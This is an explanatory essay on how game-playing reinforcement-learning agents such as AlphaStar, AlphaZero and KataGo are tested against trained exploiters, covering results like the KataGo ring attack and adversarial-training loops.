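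Nobody can run that check in a large game, and there the exploiter's starting point mattered a great deal. Timbers and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, each running 800 simulations before every Go move. Exploiters that faced this full-strength opponent from the start eventually won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. Neither version looks exploitable from these results, since the exploiters lost more games than they won.

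The researchers then trained the exploiter against gradually stronger versions of AlphaZero, starting with one simulation per move, then 10, then 50, and so on up to 800. Its win rate reached around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) interprets the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at the full 800 simulations. Under either interpretation, the earlier test had missed a serious weakness.

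In poker, a weak exploiter can give erratic results. An older method, local best response, looks only a short way ahead and judges positions by a rule of thumb. With a wide choice of bet sizes, it won 0.76 big blinds a hand against the poker program Slumbot (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). When researchers made it check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 3.76. A perfect exploiter could never gain from having fewer options, so the lower figure mostly reflects the limits of the method. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter won 1.26 big blinds a hand against a reproduction of Slumbot, more than local best response won unrestricted but only about a third of what it won when restricted.

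One precaution is to train several different exploiters and keep the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a test with three learning methods, all of which stopped improving within 200 rounds of training. The two weaker ones came within 6% of the strongest. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could have settled on the same easy exploit and missed a better one.

When new exploiters do worse against later versions of an agent, the result is also ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained new exploiters against successive frozen versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They earned less against later versions, eventually only about 0.25 units. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but the exploiters may also have been too simple for the later versions. The falling ratings of AlphaStar's main exploiters are ambiguous for the same reason.

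The exploiter's final score also doesn't show how hard a weakness was to find. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds with a much more sensible one that had almost identical exploitability (1 and 1.01). The sensible player was harder for the exploiter to learn to beat.

### No published test of AlphaStar

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a new exploiter can beat AlphaStar's final agents. The closest equivalent in DeepMind's later work is the robustness score in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for learning StarCraft II from human replays alone. The score depends on an agent's lowest win rate against a fixed set of reference agents, none of which trained to exploit it. Outsiders would also find it hard to run the exploiter test. Mathieu and colleagues released code that includes a supervised agent,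 but they do not list the league's main agents among its contents.

ROA-Star's repeated games with professionals are the closest substitute in StarCraft for training a new exploiter, but each professional played only 20 games, far fewer than a new network would play in training. Evidence about exploiters that can play millions of games has to come from outside StarCraft.

### A small league in Street Fighter

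Zihan Ding's 2026 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, reports the test for a league with AlphaStar's three types of agent. The study originated in *FightLadder* (2024), a fighting-game benchmark. The agents played Street Fighter II, with Ryu on both sides. Each side of the screen had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

The comparison included four other ways of training two players, as well as an agent that had only learned to beat the game's built-in opponent. For each method, the researchers froze the highest-rated agent and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. These are the exploiters' average win rates over three runs:

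| How the frozen agent trained | Frozen agent on the left | Frozen agent on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in opponent only | 99% | 99% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
| Two agents, each against the other's latest version | 96% | 91% |
| The same, with one agent learning more slowly | 96% | 90% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| League | 94% | 94% |

A new exploiter beat every agent almost every time. The league's agent did best on the left side, by two percentage points, but on the right side only fictitious self-play and the built-in-opponent agent did worse. Averaged over both sides, the exploiter beat the league's agent 94% of the time, compared with 92.5% for PSRO and 97.5% for fictitious self-play. Several of these figures varied by three to five points between runs, so the league had no clear advantage in this test.

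The league's best agent on the left had an Elo of 1,682, compared with 1,082 for the simplest two-agent method, and had trained for about 14 times as many steps. The extra training made it much stronger against the opponents in the rating pool, but a new exploiter could still beat it almost as easily as it could beat the simpler method's agent.

Ding concludes that methods such as league training and PSRO can make agents more robust, since the agent trained only against the built-in opponent lost 99% of its games. The table shows a small gain over that agent, but the simple two-agent methods achieved it too. Some people also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

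However, this league was tiny. Each side trained for around 640 million steps in total, less than a sixth of the limit for a single attempt by one AlphaStar main exploiter, although steps in the two games are not equivalent. The league's agents were also only about as good as the built-in opponent, which had a higher rating than the league's best agent on the right. The result shows that copying AlphaStar's exploiter roles is not enough to make an agent robust, but leaves open how a league with far more training would do.

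### A better result in a game about sharing

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, found a much larger benefit from training against exploiters. In the paper's game, six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims a single unit of a resource or yields. If only one agent claims the unit, it gets all of it. If several claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they split the rest equally. If no agent claims it, the unit goes to whoever has the least so far.

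Most of the agents are cooperators, which train to share fairly. A defector looks after only itself. If cooperators always yielded, a defector would take everything, but if they always claimed, they would waste much of the resource even without a defector. They have to notice from the others' behaviour that an agent is taking too much, and then contest just enough of that agent's claims.

Savcı measures exploitability as

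$$\rho = \frac{\text{defectors' share of the resource}}{\text{defectors' share of the team}},$$

counting only the part of the resource that reaches someone. With one defector among six agents, $\rho = 1$ means that it gets its fair sixth, and $\rho = 6$ means that it gets everything. A value of 1.5 corresponds to a quarter of the total.

The league in this study resembles PSRO more than AlphaStar's league. It alternates between training the cooperators against all past defectors and adding a new defector trained to exploit them. Savcı then froze the cooperators and trained another defector against them. The last row of the table shows what happened when a simple script that always claims took the defector's place:

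| Training of the cooperators | Opponent in the test | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a fixed defector | Newly trained defector | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| League | Newly trained defector | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| League | Script that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

League training reduced the share of the resource taken by a lone, newly trained defector from about 32–37% to 20–25%. However, the baseline, which Savcı calls "vanilla co-training", used a defector that always claimed and never learned. Training against one learning defector, or against four, gave results statistically indistinguishable from the league's. The benefit therefore came from facing opponents that learn, and the growing pool added nothing measurable, though Savcı made this comparison only at $c=0.3$ and $c=0.5$.

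The always-claiming script shows that testing with a trained defector can understate how exploitable the cooperators are. At $c=0.9$, the script took about 65% of the resource that agents obtained, compared with the trained defector's 20%. According to Savcı, the cooperators had learned to deter defectors instead of becoming immune to them. The trained defector held back until near the end, when little time remained to punish it, while the script ignored punishment.

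A larger share isn't necessarily a better result for the defector, though. Suppose $c=0.9$ and one cooperator contests 95 of the 100 steps. The defector gets five whole units and 95 portions of 0.05, or about 9.8 units, which is 67% of the 14.5 units received in total. The trained defector took only a fifth of the total, but that came to about 19 units because so little was wasted. It may therefore have been a good reply for maximizing its own units, while the script did more damage to fairness. This ambiguity can't arise in a zero-sum game such as StarCraft.

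An exploiter also has more options in Street Fighter than in the sharing game. In the sharing game, each agent chooses between two actions and everyone's past behaviour is public, so a few generations of defectors can try much of what is possible. A Street Fighter agent has to react to the screen with precisely timed moves, and an opponent that finds one reliable weakness can exploit it until the fight ends. The measures also exaggerate the contrast between the two studies, because a small advantage in each exchange can add up to winning 94% of fights, while $\rho$ changes gradually with the amount taken.

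In both games, league training did better than training against a fixed opponent, but neither study found a clear advantage over simpler methods in which the opponent also learns.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The agents available to test in Go are much stronger. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by self-play and chooses its moves using tree search. Its search is usually measured in "visits" per move, roughly the number of continuations it examines.

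Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's strongest network of 2022 and trained attackers against it. An attacker could query the network, as in Timbers and colleagues' method, but could not access its weights. The attacker started as a random network and trained against successively stronger early versions of KataGo, then against increasing amounts of search.

The initial attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

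So Wang and colleagues attacked the repaired program. This time the attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture all of it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often didn't fall until one move before the capture. An exploiter that relied on its opponent's estimates for early feedback, as in the Minimax Exploiter method, would have received no sign that this plan was working.

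The ring attack beat the original network in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker is a specialist, like AlphaStar's main exploiters, and loses to amateur Go players. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

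Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. The final AlphaStar agents' 90 anonymous ladder games are much weaker evidence of robustness than KataGo's years of use.

### Can training on the attacks close the gap?

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack is under way. This soon stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

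Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest, and *Beyond the Board*, a post about their work, gives one of the results at high search. Each network in the table faced an attacker trained or adapted to beat it, except that the December 2023 attacker's results are for the same attacker at two search levels:

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
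|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any training on ring attacks | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The defence made KataGo harder to beat than it had been in 2022, but it did not improve steadily after that. Some of the variation probably comes from the attackers, which had different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that did not involve rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

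They then built a loop that resembles league training more closely. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender learned quickly. It usually won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, and it didn't forget how to beat earlier ones.

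The final attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits, with 26% as much training computation. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker from an early version of the original one, without access to the intermediate defenders. It beat the final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training stopped helping. The loop had therefore provided some protection, but only when the defender could search more deeply.

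The final attacker beat even the defenders from rounds five, six and eight, which had looked more robust than the others because they did well against their own attackers. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those earlier attackers had got stuck during training. AlphaStar's designers could have faced the same problem whenever a main exploiter reached its time limit without finding a weakness.

Almost all the attacks in the loop were variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can easily learn to defend against them, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings can differ in size, in what they enclose and in how the neighbouring groups are placed, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings rarely occur in self-play, so the network gets little practice. An attacker will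 probably stop after finding one or two flaws, because it has no reason to search for others once it is winning.

Tseng and colleagues also tested a vision transformer to see whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness. The transformer lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent that plays the same way and has the same weaknesses. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to take the cycle of attack and defence in Go further.

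### How the Go loop differs from AlphaStar's league

Both systems train specialists to beat the current agent, freeze them and make the agent practise against them. But they organize the search differently:

| | Go loop | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|
| Target of an attack | One frozen defender | For main exploiters, current main agents that keep learning |
| Starting point | The previous attacker | For main exploiters, always the supervised agent |
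| Number of attacks | Nine rounds | At least about 48 per main exploiter, plus the league exploiters |
| Share of computation spent on attackers | About 95% | 75%, a third of it on main exploiters |
| Search during play | Yes | No |
| Hidden information | No | Yes |

AlphaStar's resets directly address the problem of attackers that stop searching for new strategies once one works. In the Go loop, each attacker continued from the last one, so it is less surprising that they all kept using rings. Resetting might not have changed this, though, since the attacker that started from an early version also ended up using a ring.

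Human games may not have helped much either. They can provide exploits that people already know, but nobody seems to have used the ring attack against KataGo before an attacker discovered it. The penalty for straying from human play would also make it harder for AlphaStar's exploiters to find a comparably strange strategy.

The league also divided its computation among many short attempts. One main exploiter's attempt took at most about 30 TPU-days, less than 0.2% of the league's total, which is close to the share that the passing trick took in Go. The ring attack took 14% of KataGo's computation, and the same share of AlphaStar's league would be enough for about 80 full-length main-exploiter attempts. The comparison is rough because the games and training methods differ so much. Still, dozens of short searches that each start from the beginning could miss a weakness that takes one long search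 to find.

AlphaStar also lacks the defence that worked best in Go, which is to search more deeply before each move. Extra search often helped KataGo see the danger. AlphaStar's network chooses each action directly, so it is more like KataGo without search, which lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games to the ring attack.

Hidden information gives a StarCraft exploiter another advantage, because it can conceal its preparations. KataGo lost even though it could see every stone. But hidden information also gives the defender a reason to vary its play, which could make an exploit less reliable. A StarCraft exploiter also needs more general skill than the Go attackers had, because it has to run an economy and control an army for long enough to carry out its trick. A new exploit would therefore probably take more training to learn.

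Wang and colleagues suggest that population methods such as AlphaStar's league may be more robust than self-play but would require more computation. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that PSRO might discover strategies like the ring attack and train against them automatically. Neither team tested this. A fair test would be to train one Go program in a league and another by self-play with the same total computation, then give new attackers equal time against each.
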